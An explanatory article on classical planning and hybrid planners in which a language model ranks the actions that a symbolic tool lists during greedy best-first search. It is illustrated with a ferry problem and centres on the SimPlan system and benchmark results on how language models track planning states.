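# Language models that rank actions inside a classical planner's search

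## How planning by search works and where a language model can fit in

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Classical planning, its best-studied form, assumes a complete description of the starting situation and exactly one outcome for each action. A classical planner tries actions in a formal model of the world until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows so fast with their length that the planner needs a way to choose which to try first.

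Large language models could provide that guidance. They often suggest a sensible next step but are less reliable at tracking what the step changes. In a hybrid design, therefore, a symbolic planning tool tracks the state and lists the possible actions, a language model rates those actions, and a search algorithm uses the ratings to decide what to explore. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how these parts work together.

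### A ferry and two cars

*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) explains planning with the example of a ferry that carries one car at a time between two docks. One car waits at each dock, and the cars have to swap places.

A state is a complete description of the facts that hold at one moment. Four kinds of fact are enough for any ferry problem, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) sets out: where the ferry is, where each car is, which car is aboard, and whether the ferry is empty. The first state here is:

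- the ferry is at loc1
- the ferry is empty
- car1 is at loc1
- car2 is at loc2

The goal is a shorter list, car1 at loc2 and car2 at loc1. It leaves open where the ferry ends up.

Three actions can change the state. Each has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
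|---|---|---|---|
| `sail from to` | ferry at *from*; *from* and *to* differ | ferry at *to* | ferry at *from* |
| `board car loc` | car and ferry both at *loc*; ferry empty | car on the ferry | car at *loc*; ferry empty |
| `debark car loc` | car on the ferry; ferry at *loc* | car at *loc*; ferry empty | car on the ferry |

Filling in the names of the docks and cars gives twelve candidate actions, from `sail loc1 loc1` to `debark car2 loc2`. An action is applicable in a state when all its preconditions hold there. Only `board car1 loc1` and `sail loc1 loc2` are applicable in the first state. The ferry cannot take on car2, which is at the other dock, and it has no car aboard to unload. Applicability depends entirely on the written model. Sailing from loc1 to loc1 is ruled out only because the ferry domain in *GenePlan* (2026) requires the two docks to differ. The same paper's file for Gripper,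 a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, has no such requirement, so moving from a room to itself is applicable there.

The arithmetic of effects is simple. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, describe FF, the most successful automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition, and define an action *a* by three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). If the state *S* contains all of pre(*a*), then

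Result(*S*, *a*) = (*S* ∪ add(*a*)) − del(*a*)

and otherwise the result is undefined. Boarding car1 adds "car1 is on the ferry" and deletes both "car1 is at loc1" and "the ferry is empty". Everything else stays as it was, so the new state has the ferry at loc1, car1 aboard and car2 at loc2.

A valid plan is a sequence in which each action is applicable when its turn comes and after which the goal holds. Six actions do it:

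| Step | Action | Ferry | car1 | car2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | loc1 | loc1 | loc2 |
| 1 | `board car1 loc1` | loc1 | aboard | loc2 |
| 2 | `sail loc1 loc2` | loc2 | aboard | loc2 |
| 3 | `debark car1 loc2` | loc2 | loc2 | loc2 |
| 4 | `board car2 loc2` | loc2 | loc2 | aboard |
| 5 | `sail loc2 loc1` | loc1 | loc2 | aboard |
| 6 | `debark car2 loc1` | loc1 | loc2 | loc1 |

No shorter plan exists. Each car has to board and debark, which makes four actions, and the ferry has to cross twice because it holds only one car. Optimal planning requires a plan of minimum cost, such as this one. Satisficing planning allows any valid plan, even one with an unnecessary crossing.

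The standard format for giving a planner all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the planning competition. A domain file holds the kinds of fact and the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The same ferry domain file therefore works for any number of cars. The original manual, *PDDL*, illustrates the problem file with an errand in which a dictionary and a briefcase must go to the office while the paycheck in the briefcase stays at home. The domain file is the core of the planner's world model, meaning whatever determines which actions are applicable in a state and what state each one leads to.

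### Greedy best-first search

The two-car ferry problem has only 16 reachable states, so a program can go through them all. With ten cars and five docks, there are more than 146 million, so planners generate states as they search. In each step, called an expansion, the search takes a state from a queue and generates one successor for each applicable action.

Greedy best-first search always expands the queued state with the best score, wherever in the tree it lies. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe the version in LAMA, which won the satisficing track of the 2008 competition. Without its refinements, it runs like this:

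1. Put the first state in the queue.
2. Take out the state with the best score. If the search has expanded that state before, throw it away and take the next.
3. If the state satisfies the goal, trace the actions back to the start and return them as the plan.
4. Otherwise record the state as expanded, generate its successors, score them and put them in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, no plan exists.

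The search is greedy because it scores a state only by how promising it looks, ignoring how many actions it took to get there. A related algorithm, A*, adds that number of actions to the score, and LAMA switches to a weighted version of A* once it has a first plan to improve.

The queue also lets the search recover from mistakes. FF's main search method keeps no such queue. It looks for the nearest state with a better score, appends the path to its plan and never backtracks. This is fast, but some problems contain dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal, and one wrong commitment can leave the search stuck in one. When this method fails, FF starts again from scratch with greedy best-first search.

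A search is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

### Scoring states and scoring moves

The score usually comes from a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. FF's heuristic rests on a fiction in which actions never delete anything. A ferry that has sailed to loc2 is then also still at loc1, and the problem becomes easy enough for the planner to solve afresh in every state it evaluates. The number of actions in this relaxed plan is the estimate. For the first ferry state the shortest relaxed plan has five actions, one fewer than the real plan, because the ferry never has to sail back. After boarding car1 it has four. After sailing away empty it still has five, so boarding gets the better score, and rightly. (FF itself settles for a reasonably short relaxed plan, since finding the shortest is NP-hard.)

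An action ranking assigns scores or probabilities to the applicable actions of one state, to indicate which to try first. It is also called a policy, which *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) defines as a distribution over the possible next states or, equivalently, over the actions that lead to them. A ranking compares only the actions available in a single state, whereas a heuristic puts every state in the queue on one scale, so that a search can compare a state three actions deep with one forty actions deep. A ranking may therefore identify the best action in a hopeless state without indicating that the state is hopeless. *Learning Generalized Relational Heuristic Networks for Model-Agnostic Planning* (2020) gives this as the reason action probabilities can guide a search poorly when used alone, and combines them with an estimate of the remaining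 cost.

The word "ranking" is also used for some heuristics. Greedy best-first search uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so some researchers train heuristics merely to put states in the right order. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) reviews this approach. These systems rank states rather than actions, so they count as heuristics here.

Planners had a rough form of action ranking long before language models. FF does it with little extra computation, using the relaxed plan it has already computed. It calls an applicable action "helpful" if the action achieves something that the relaxed plan needs at its first time step. Hoffmann and Nebel illustrate this with Gripper. A robot in room A holds two balls that belong in room B. It can move to room B or drop either ball in room A, and only the move is helpful, which cuts the choice from three actions to one. In the first ferry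 state, the test rules out neither applicable action. The relaxed plan needs both car1 aboard and the ferry at loc2, so both actions are helpful, and the test doesn't rank helpful actions against each other.

During its first, fast search, FF discards the unhelpful actions altogether. This pruning can remove every solution, as Hoffmann and Nebel show with a small constructed problem, so FF turns it off when it falls back on greedy best-first search. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), on FF's extension to numeric problems, describes the same fallback.

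LAMA is less strict about its "preferred operators" (operator is its term for an action) and keeps the other actions available. It puts all successor states into its regular queues, and also puts those reached by a preferred operator into extra queues. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA takes the next 1,000 states from the extra queues. LAMA inherited this mechanism from Fast Downward, the planner it is built on. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains that Fast Downward can also treat FF's helpful actions as preferred. The preference matters more because LAMA computes a state's own estimate only when it expands that state. Until then the state has its parent's score, so only the preferred label distinguishes the successors of one state.

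### Getting a ranking out of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. Chat software samples from these probabilities to write new text, but a program can instead supply a fixed list of phrases and get the probability of each. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used this method on a kitchen robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Scoring a fixed list limits the choice to actions the robot has the skills to do, whereas a model that writes freely may answer a request for an apple by suggesting a trip to a nearby store.

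As an invented example, suppose a model is given a description of the ferry's first state and the goal, and assigns a probability of 0.04 to the text `board car1 loc1` and 0.01 to `sail loc1 loc2`. The remaining probability goes to phrases that are not on the list. Dividing each of the two numbers by their sum gives scores of 0.8 for boarding and 0.2 for sailing, which rank the actions. These probabilities also depend on wording. Each additional word multiplies the probability by another number below one, so an action with a long name starts at a disadvantage.

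Alternatively, a prompt can list the applicable actions and ask the model to choose one, order them or give each a number. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, combine this kind of prompting with probabilities. One of their prompts asks whether a proposed step is correct, and the score is the probability that the next word is "Yes". For block-stacking problems they used the probability of the action's text, which they remark was informative when only a few steps remained and less reliable when the goal was distant. This is a problem for a planner because early choices determine whether the largest parts of the tree are searched. Hirsch and colleagues built SimPlan, which trains a small model specifically to rank actions.

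### One round of the hybrid loop

The search, the tool and the model can each handle part of a single expansion. The search takes the first ferry state from the queue. The tool lists the applicable actions, `board car1 loc1` and `sail loc1 loc2`. The model receives the state, the goal and those two actions, and returns a score of 0.8 for boarding and 0.2 for sailing. The tool applies each action and computes the two resulting states, neither of which satisfies the goal. The search adds both states to the queue, placing the one reached by boarding first.

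In the next round, car1 is aboard, and the tool lists two actions, sailing to loc2 and putting car1 back ashore. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Putting the car ashore recreates the first state, which the search has already expanded, so the search drops that branch whatever its score. The search then compares the two-action partial plan that ends in sailing with the one-action plan still in the queue. Multiplying the probabilities along each plan gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the search continues from the two-action plan.

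However, a product of action scores shrinks with every action. If each action scores 0.8, the product falls below 0.2 after eight actions, and the search goes back to the neglected branch even if nothing has gone wrong. The planner's designer therefore has to choose how to combine the scores of single actions into a score for a partial plan. Levin tree search, the method behind *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, divides the cost of the path so far by the product and expands the state with the lowest result, which penalises length even more. Averaging the scores over the actions removes most of the penalty.

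If the model's first two numbers were swapped, sailing would get 0.8 and boarding 0.2. With sensible later rankings, the ferry would then cross empty, fetch car2, and take car1 over. This plan would be valid, but it would have seven actions when six are enough.

### What a bad ranking can and cannot do

Every partial plan in the queue begins at the first state, grows only by actions that the tool has listed as applicable, and carries the state that the tool computed. The search returns a plan only when that state contains every goal fact. The language model's numbers affect only the order in which the search takes partial plans from the queue. So if the tool's model of the problem is right and the search checks the goal, a bad ranking can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but it cannot produce an invalid plan.

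Both conditions are needed. Suppose the ferry's domain file lacked the precondition that the ferry be empty before a car boards. The tool would accept plans that put two cars on a one-car ferry, and neither the search nor the goal check would detect the error. An error in the first state or the goal causes the same kind of problem.

A search is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. On a finite state space, a search guided by a model's rankings is complete, given enough time and memory, as long as the low-rated actions stay in the queue. *Learning Generalized Relational Heuristic Networks for Model-Agnostic Planning* states a theorem to this effect for A* guided by a trained network. A system that keeps only the model's top few actions is not complete, and neither is FF when it prunes with helpful actions. A system that stops after a fixed number of expansions is also incomplete,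 so its failure to find a plan is no evidence that none exists.

### Giving the model more of the work

Some designs give the language model a larger role than ranking actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tests models that write the whole plan, which a separate validator then checks. The validator catches invalid plans but cannot supply a plan the model failed to find.

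The model can also act as a translator. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turns an English description into a PDDL problem file, a classical planner solves it using a domain file written by a human expert, and GPT-4 puts the plan back into English. On 20 tasks from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, this gave optimal plans for 90%, compared with 15% when GPT-4 planned by itself, with a worked example in the prompt in both cases. Without the example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any of seven domains, and one of the files GPT-4 wrote contained an invented predicate and omitted the fact that a block was on the table. The planner is still sound and complete for the problem in the file, but that may not be the problem the user had. In many later systems, the model writes the domain file as well. According to *TESS* (2026), most work of this kind is still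 largely confined to small classical problems and is weak where there are many objects.

A language model can also both simulate actions and rank them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such designs, including RAP, by Hao and colleagues. In RAP's Blocksworld test, the domain's rules supplied the list of valid actions, but the language model predicted what each action would change. RAP explored possible plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which extends a tree of possibilities while balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has rarely tried. With LLaMA-33B, an open model, RAP solved 64% of problems two to six steps long, while prompting the same model to reason step by step failed almost completely. The soundness argument no longer applies, though, because the goal check uses a state that the model predicted. If one prediction leaves a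 moved block in its old position, the search can approve a plan that fails.

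## The errors language models made when they had to simulate the world themselves

Hirsch and colleagues found that language models often made the kind of prediction errors that can mislead RAP, so they gave SimPlan an external tool to track the state. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open models in five domains: Ferry, Blocksworld, Grippers, Minigrid (a robot collects keys and unlocks doors on a map) and Depots (hoists stack crates, and trucks move them between sites).

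In the first test, each model received a starting state and a list of actions, and had to give the resulting state. The prompt explained every action's preconditions and effects in English and included solved examples. GPT-4 Turbo got 69% right on average. Llama-3 70B came next with 39%, and no other model exceeded 26%.

For the second, the models were given a state and four actions and had to pick the applicable one. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right action 71% of the time and Llama-3 57%, where guessing gives 25%. Falcon-180B and Llama-2 scored slightly below guessing. The models' output was not restricted to the four options, and in one ferry problem Llama-3 answered with an action that was not among them, unloading a car that was not aboard.

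| Domain | State, GPT-4 Turbo | State, Llama-3 | Applicable action, GPT-4 Turbo | Applicable action, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 68% | 36% | 62% | 52% |
| Ferry | 90% | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Grippers | 86% | 72% | 86% | 72% |
| Depots | 16% | 8% | 84% | 58% |
| Minigrid | 86% | 20% | 38% | 28% |

GPT-4 Turbo could rarely describe a state correctly in Depots, which has many kinds of object, but it usually found the applicable action there. This may be because a correct state description needs every fact, while an action's applicability depends only on its few preconditions. In Minigrid, however, the model did better at describing states than at finding the applicable action.

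Averaged over the models, success in predicting the state fell by about 80% as the number of actions rose from one to seven. Llama-3 did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo with a single action but fell behind as the lists of actions grew longer.

### What the mistakes looked like

Hirsch and colleagues sorted a sample of 30 wrong states by type:

- 10 put an object in two incompatible conditions at once, such as a ball both in the robot's grip and in a room.
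- 8 ignored an action, such as a door that stayed locked after the robot had unlocked it.
- 5 left out a fact.
- 4 included the result of an action that never happened.
- 3 confused an object's location with that of the robot or ferry.

The actions the models invented were sometimes sensible. In one problem, the list of actions ended with the ferry sailing to a dock with a car aboard. GPT-4 Turbo reported that the car was ashore and the ferry was empty, as if the ferry had then unloaded the car.

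The same model made a mistake in Blocksworld that shows how such an error affects a planner. At the start, b5 is on b1, b1 is on b4, and b2, b3 and b4 are on the table. In seven actions, the arm puts b5 on the table, moves b1 onto b3, moves b4 onto b2 and picks up b5 again.

| Block | Correct final state | GPT-4 Turbo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | on b3, clear | on b3 |
| b2 | on the table | on the table |
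| b3 | on the table | on b1, clear |
| b4 | on b2, clear | on b2, clear |
| b5 | in the arm | in the arm |

Most of this answer is right, but it has b1 and b3 each on top of the other. At the next step, a planner that relied on it would consider stacking b5 on b3, which looks clear but actually has b1 on it. The planner would also wrongly rule out stacking b5 on b1, because b3 appears to be on b1.

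### How errors build up over a plan

Suppose a model updates the state correctly with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that the state is still correct after *t* steps is then *p*^*t*.

| Accuracy per step | Right after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | practically never |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
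| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can manage. The chance of a correct state drops to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. It falls below one half at step 14 when *p* is 0.95, and at step 693 when *p* is 0.999. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets a model track a much longer plan. LAMA's plans for Hirsch and colleagues' larger Blocksworld problems average 88.5 actions, and a model with 0.95 accuracy per step would have about a 1% chance of tracking the state correctly to the end of a plan that long.

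Measured accuracy does not always fall as it would if errors were independent. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events, such as moving objects or reflecting part of the grid. The models had to write out the final grid in one answer, without tools. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 95% of the time after one event, 45% after 16 and 13% after 64. With an independent 5% chance of error at each event, it would have been right 44% of the time after 16 events, close to the observed figure, but only 4% after 64.

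One likely reason for the better result at 64 events is that the tasks differed in difficulty. On histories of 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 tasks that relabelled connected regions, but only 17 of 96 that grew or eroded them. Average accuracy over a mix of easy and hard tasks falls more slowly than *p*^*t*. For example, a model that never errs on half of its tasks and is 90% accurate per step on the rest averages 95% on single steps. After 50 steps it is still right about half the time, whereas 0.95^50 is about 8%.

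Errors within one task are not independent either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that *p*^*t* fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 poorly on long, repetitive tasks. These included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with the solution method spelled out in the prompt. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention accumulate, and that the output goes wrong once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2 it reduces to

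accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 10, 92% at length 20 and 33% at length 50. So a model can look flawless on short tests and still fail soon afterwards. The formula matched most of the eight tasks, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

A model's earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. The more wrong totals they planted in the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 could also add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, while large models answering directly failed beyond about six. However, these models only had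 to track one number, and a planning state may contain dozens of facts.

Finally, a later action can correct an error. If a model misses the ferry's crossing to loc2, its record of the ferry's location becomes correct again when the ferry sails back to loc1. The formula counts that run as a failure even if every fact in the final state is correct.

### Recomputing the state at every step

A planning tool stops this build-up because it computes each new state from the previous state it computed, not from the model's understanding of that state. If the problem description is correct, the tool's state is still correct after 50 steps. The model may still misread the state when it ranks the actions. If it misreads 5% of states, it ranks from a correct understanding 95% of the time at both step 1 and step 50. Without the tool, the figure at step 50 would be 8%, assuming independent errors.

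A hybrid planner also prevents errors from invented actions, because the search decides which action to apply. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examined a model that traces how a program changes its variables, using a task with up to 128 successive rearrangements of five items. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps when it had to write down the actions as well as the states. When the researchers supplied the correct actions, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps. Most of the failures on long sequences had come from hallucinated actions.

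Some researchers have tried to limit these errors without a planning tool. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that shows the model only the current state and asks for one move and the next state. Earlier mistakes in the conversation can no longer mislead the model, but a wrong state still becomes the input to the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) adds voting, in which the system samples answers to each step until one leads by a fixed margin. The system completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves without an error. Voting takes several model calls for every move, whereas a planning tool updates the state without any.

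### Newer models on the same skills

Choosing from four answers is easier than producing the complete list of applicable actions that a planner needs. *ACPBench* (2024), a collection of questions about planning, used the four-option format, and Llama-3 8B answered 31% of its applicability questions correctly. *ProRAC* (2025) reports 90% for GPT-4o and 100% for DeepSeek V3 on the Ferry questions, but 40% and 70% on Rovers, where vehicles gather and transmit data.

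*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options. A model had to list every applicable action, and its answer counted only if the list was exactly right. GPT-4o succeeded 25% of the time and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 44%. Both scored much higher, 78% and 89%, when asked what a single action would change. Small error rates add up over a long list. A model that judges each of eight actions correctly with probability 0.9 gets all eight right only 43% of the time, if its errors are independent. Kokel and colleagues point out that a planner that misses an applicable action may miss a solution, while one that accepts an invented action may return a false solution.

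Kokel and colleagues cut most models' answers off at 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have lowered scores by leaving little room for reasoning. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, listed the right actions only 5% of the time. The standard prompt also lowered scores by describing the problem only in English. When the researchers added the PDDL files, DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 32% on listing actions and from 76% to 88% on stating effects.

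Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put the same questions to newer open models and allowed much longer answers. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning, listed the applicable actions correctly 39% of the time and stated an action's effects correctly 76% of the time. Larger models and more reasoning improved both skills, but Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Giving models four answers to choose from, instead of having them write the list, raised average accuracy at identifying applicable actions from 16% to 79%.

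The models may contain some of the missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3.5 models to tell whether a proposed set of effects was correct. The classifier was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of all cases it was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

When Qwen3.5-27B had to write a Python program to simulate each problem, its score on effects dropped from 76% to 13%, and its score on applicable actions dropped from 39% to 28%. The program enumerated the states correctly for only 325 of the benchmark's 1,040 questions, and all 325 of those answers were correct.

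Models that answer without reasoning are bad at predicting state changes, even when given the right code. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven recent models the current state, an action and the code that carries out the action. When the action changed the state, no model predicted the new state correctly more than 23% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted the environment's reply correctly in 76% of these cases but the new state in only 23%, so a plausible reply is poor evidence that a model has tracked the state change.

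### Choosing which goal to pursue first

Even with a correct state and a complete list of actions, a model must still decide what to do next. In an appendix, Hirsch and colleagues tested part of that decision by giving each model two goals and asking which to pursue first.

In Blocksworld the order of the goals matters because achieving one goal can undo another. If b1 has to end up on b2 and b2 on b3, it makes sense to put b2 on b3 first, since otherwise b1 has to come off again before the arm can move b2. In Minigrid the robot must open an outer door before it can reach an inner one. In Ferry and Grippers either order works, so the choice depended on which goal would take fewer actions.

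| Model | Blocksworld | Minigrid | Ferry | Grippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 86% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3 | 66% | 79% | 60% | 80% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The other five models scored between 50% and 69%. Unlike the prompts for the other two tests, these contained no solved examples, which may have lowered the scores. In Ferry, GPT-4 Turbo predicted the state correctly 90% of the time and found the applicable action 84% of the time, but did little better than chance at judging which goal was closer. In Minigrid, it was good at ordering goals and poor at recognising applicable actions. An external world model would correct the Minigrid weakness but not the Ferry one, because judging which goal is closer is a ranking task.

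Kokel and colleagues came closer to testing action ranking. They asked models for a next action and counted it as correct only if it brought the goal one step nearer along a shortest plan. GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time and o1-preview 80%. Both scored much lower when listing all the applicable actions, but naming one good action is also less demanding than producing a complete list. DeepSeek V3's accuracy in choosing a next action generally fell as the goal became more distant, but in the Ferry and Satellite domains it rose again at larger distances.

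## SimPlan: a trained ranker inside greedy best-first search

Hirsch and colleagues designed SimPlan to address the errors they had measured. It combines a planning tool, greedy best-first search and a small language model, which they trained separately for each domain on plans from the LAMA planner.

### The search loop

The search keeps a queue of partial plans, each stored with the state it leads to. At first the queue holds only the initial state with an empty plan. The program then repeats these steps:

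1. Take the partial plan with the best score out of the queue.
2. Have the tool list the actions applicable in the state at the end of that plan.
3. Have the tool apply each action and compute the resulting state.
4. Skip any resulting state that the search has generated before.
5. Record each new state as seen, add the action to the plan, score the longer plan and put it in the queue.
6. If a new state satisfies the goal, return its plan.

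The loop stops without a plan when it reaches a step limit.

Language models usually write text with beam search, which extends a fixed number of candidate sequences in parallel and discards the rest. Hirsch and colleagues chose a queue instead because the candidates in a beam tend to cluster in one small region of the search space, and because beam search cannot return to an earlier plan to try a different action.

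SimPlan discards repeated states earlier than basic greedy best-first search does. The basic search discards a state only if it has already expanded it, so the queue can hold two plans for the same state, and the better one comes out first. SimPlan records a state as soon as it generates it, so if it first reaches the state by a poor plan and later finds a good plan, it discards the good plan and the state stays near the back of the queue.

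### What the queue cap does to completeness

Hirsch and colleagues limit the queue to 1,000 partial plans to save memory, so a full queue has to drop plans, presumably those with the worst scores. Without this cap and the step limit, SimPlan would be complete on any finite problem.

SimPlan cannot recover a dropped plan, because the search has already recorded the plan's final state as seen. If the search later finds a better route to that state, it skips the route as a repetition. When every solution passes through a dropped state, SimPlan fails on a solvable problem however long it runs. Unlike FF, SimPlan does not restart without the restriction when its search fails.

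The queue can fill quickly. With ten stacks of blocks on the table, a robot arm has about ten possible actions at each step. If each expansion adds ten plans to the queue and removes one, the queue is full after 111 expansions. LAMA's plans for the large Blocksworld problems average 88.5 actions, so even a search that makes few mistakes could reach the cap before it finds a plan.

The cap does not affect soundness, because it only removes plans from the queue. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues) describes early hybrids that paired language models with limited external search as unsound and incomplete. SimPlan is sound but incomplete. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning algorithm STRIPS as also sound and incomplete, yet powerful for its time.

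### Scoring a partial plan

The ranker gives each applicable action a probability *P*, which depends on the state and the goal *G*. A partial plan of *n* actions then has the cost

*h* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *P*(*a*₁ | *s*₀, *G*) + … + ln *P*(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *G*)]

which is the average negative log probability of its actions. A lower cost means that the ranker found the actions more probable. (The published pseudocode takes out the plan with the highest value. Combined with the minus sign, that would favour the least probable plans, so it must be a slip.)

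Suppose the initial state has two applicable actions, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. The search expands A first, but the ranker assigns equal probability to all four actions that follow it.

| Partial plan | Probabilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| A, then any of its four successors | 0.6, 0.25 | 0.949 |

All four extensions of A now have a slightly higher cost than B, so the search expands B next. If B leads to an action with probability 0.9, the two-action plan has a cost of 0.511, which is lower than the cost of B alone. A sum of negative log probabilities cannot fall as actions are added.

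Hirsch and colleagues chose the average so that the search would not penalise long plans. If A had led to three equally likely actions instead of four, the average for each extension would be 0.805, and the search would continue with them. With a product of probabilities, each extension would score 0.2 against 0.4 for B, and the search would switch to B.

Each new action changes the average less than the one before, which is a drawback in long plans. If a plan has 20 actions with probability 0.9 each, the search could add 34 actions with probability 0.25 before the plan's cost rose above B's. Alternatives late in a plan also get much lower costs than alternatives near its start. An action with probability 0.1 gives the plan a cost of 2.303 as its first step, but only 0.215 as its twentieth, after nineteen steps with probability 0.9. The search therefore revisits recent decisions long before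 early ones, even if the mistake was in the first step.

Hirsch and colleagues call this cost a heuristic, but it measures how plausible the actions so far are according to the ranker. The standard score for greedy best-first search in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) is instead an estimate of the distance to the goal. In SimPlan, a state's closeness to the goal affects its cost only through the probabilities of the actions that led there.

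### How the ranker compares a state with an action

The ranker is the encoder of Flan-T5 base, a small open language model. An encoder turns a text into vectors, one for each token, and does not generate text. Each vector depends on the surrounding words, so the vector for "car1" can encode that car1 is waiting at loc1 and has to get to loc2.

Hirsch and colleagues treat the choice of an action as a search for documents. The state and the goal, written out in words, form the query, and each action is a short document. They take the comparison from Khattab and Zaharia's *ColBERT* (2020), a system for finding text passages. For every token in the query, it finds the most similar token in the document and adds up these maximum similarities:

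score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

where *q*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*-th query token and *d*ⱼ that of the *j*-th document token.

Here is an invented example with a query of only three tokens, compared with the action `board car1 loc1`:

| Query token | board | car1 | loc1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| loc1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| empty | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

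The score for boarding is 2.4. If the only other applicable action, `sail loc1 loc2`, scores 1.7, the probabilities are 0.67 for boarding and 0.33 for sailing. This is the usual conversion, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum.

This method sums over the tokens of the query, which are the same for all actions in a state, so it does not put long names at a disadvantage, whereas scoring an action by the probability of its text does. A longer action has a slight advantage because it has more tokens to match.

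SimPlan also saves computing time by computing each action's vectors once and storing them, since they do not depend on the state. With 25 blocks, Blocksworld has 1,250 possible actions: 25 for picking up, 25 for putting down, and 600 each for stacking and unstacking. After encoding these, SimPlan needs only one encoder pass per expansion, for the state and the goal, however many actions are applicable.

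### Training on LAMA's plans

For each domain, Hirsch and colleagues generated 100 small training problems and solved them with LAMA. Each state along a plan gives one training example, with LAMA's next action as the right answer. They made 100 versions of each problem by renaming the objects, so that block b2 might become b24. LAMA's plans for small problems average between 8 and 20 actions, depending on the domain, so each domain has roughly 80,000 to 200,000 examples after renaming. Training one ranker took 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

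The ranker also needs wrong answers to compare with the right one. Some come from the same training batch, where the correct action for one state serves as a wrong action for all the others. These are often easy to reject, so Hirsch and colleagues added "hard negatives", which look almost like the right answer. They made them in three ways:

- They swapped the type of action, turning `debark car1 loc1` into `board car1 loc1`.
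- They reversed the order of the objects, turning `sail loc1 loc2` into `sail loc2 loc1`.
- They put in random objects, turning `board car2 loc2` into `board car1 loc1`.

In Ferry, the first two changes always produce an action that is inapplicable in the same state. The tool would never offer such an action, so part of the training teaches the ranker a distinction it does not need during the search.

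Training on a single plan also leads the ranker to give good actions low probabilities when several are equally good. If ten cars are waiting beside the ferry and all have to go to the same dock, any of them could board first, but LAMA's plan shows only one of them doing so. The best a ranker can do is give each car a probability of 0.1. That step then gets a penalty of 2.303 (−ln 0.1), as large as the penalty for a step the ranker rates as a likely mistake.

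Hirsch and colleagues plotted the ranker's vectors for the Ferry domain. The actions clustered by the ferry's location, which they took as evidence that the model had learned which actions are applicable. But each action's name includes the dock, so the clusters may only reflect shared words. States also clustered by the next action in LAMA's plan. This is better evidence that the ranker uses the goal, although the states came from only five training problems.

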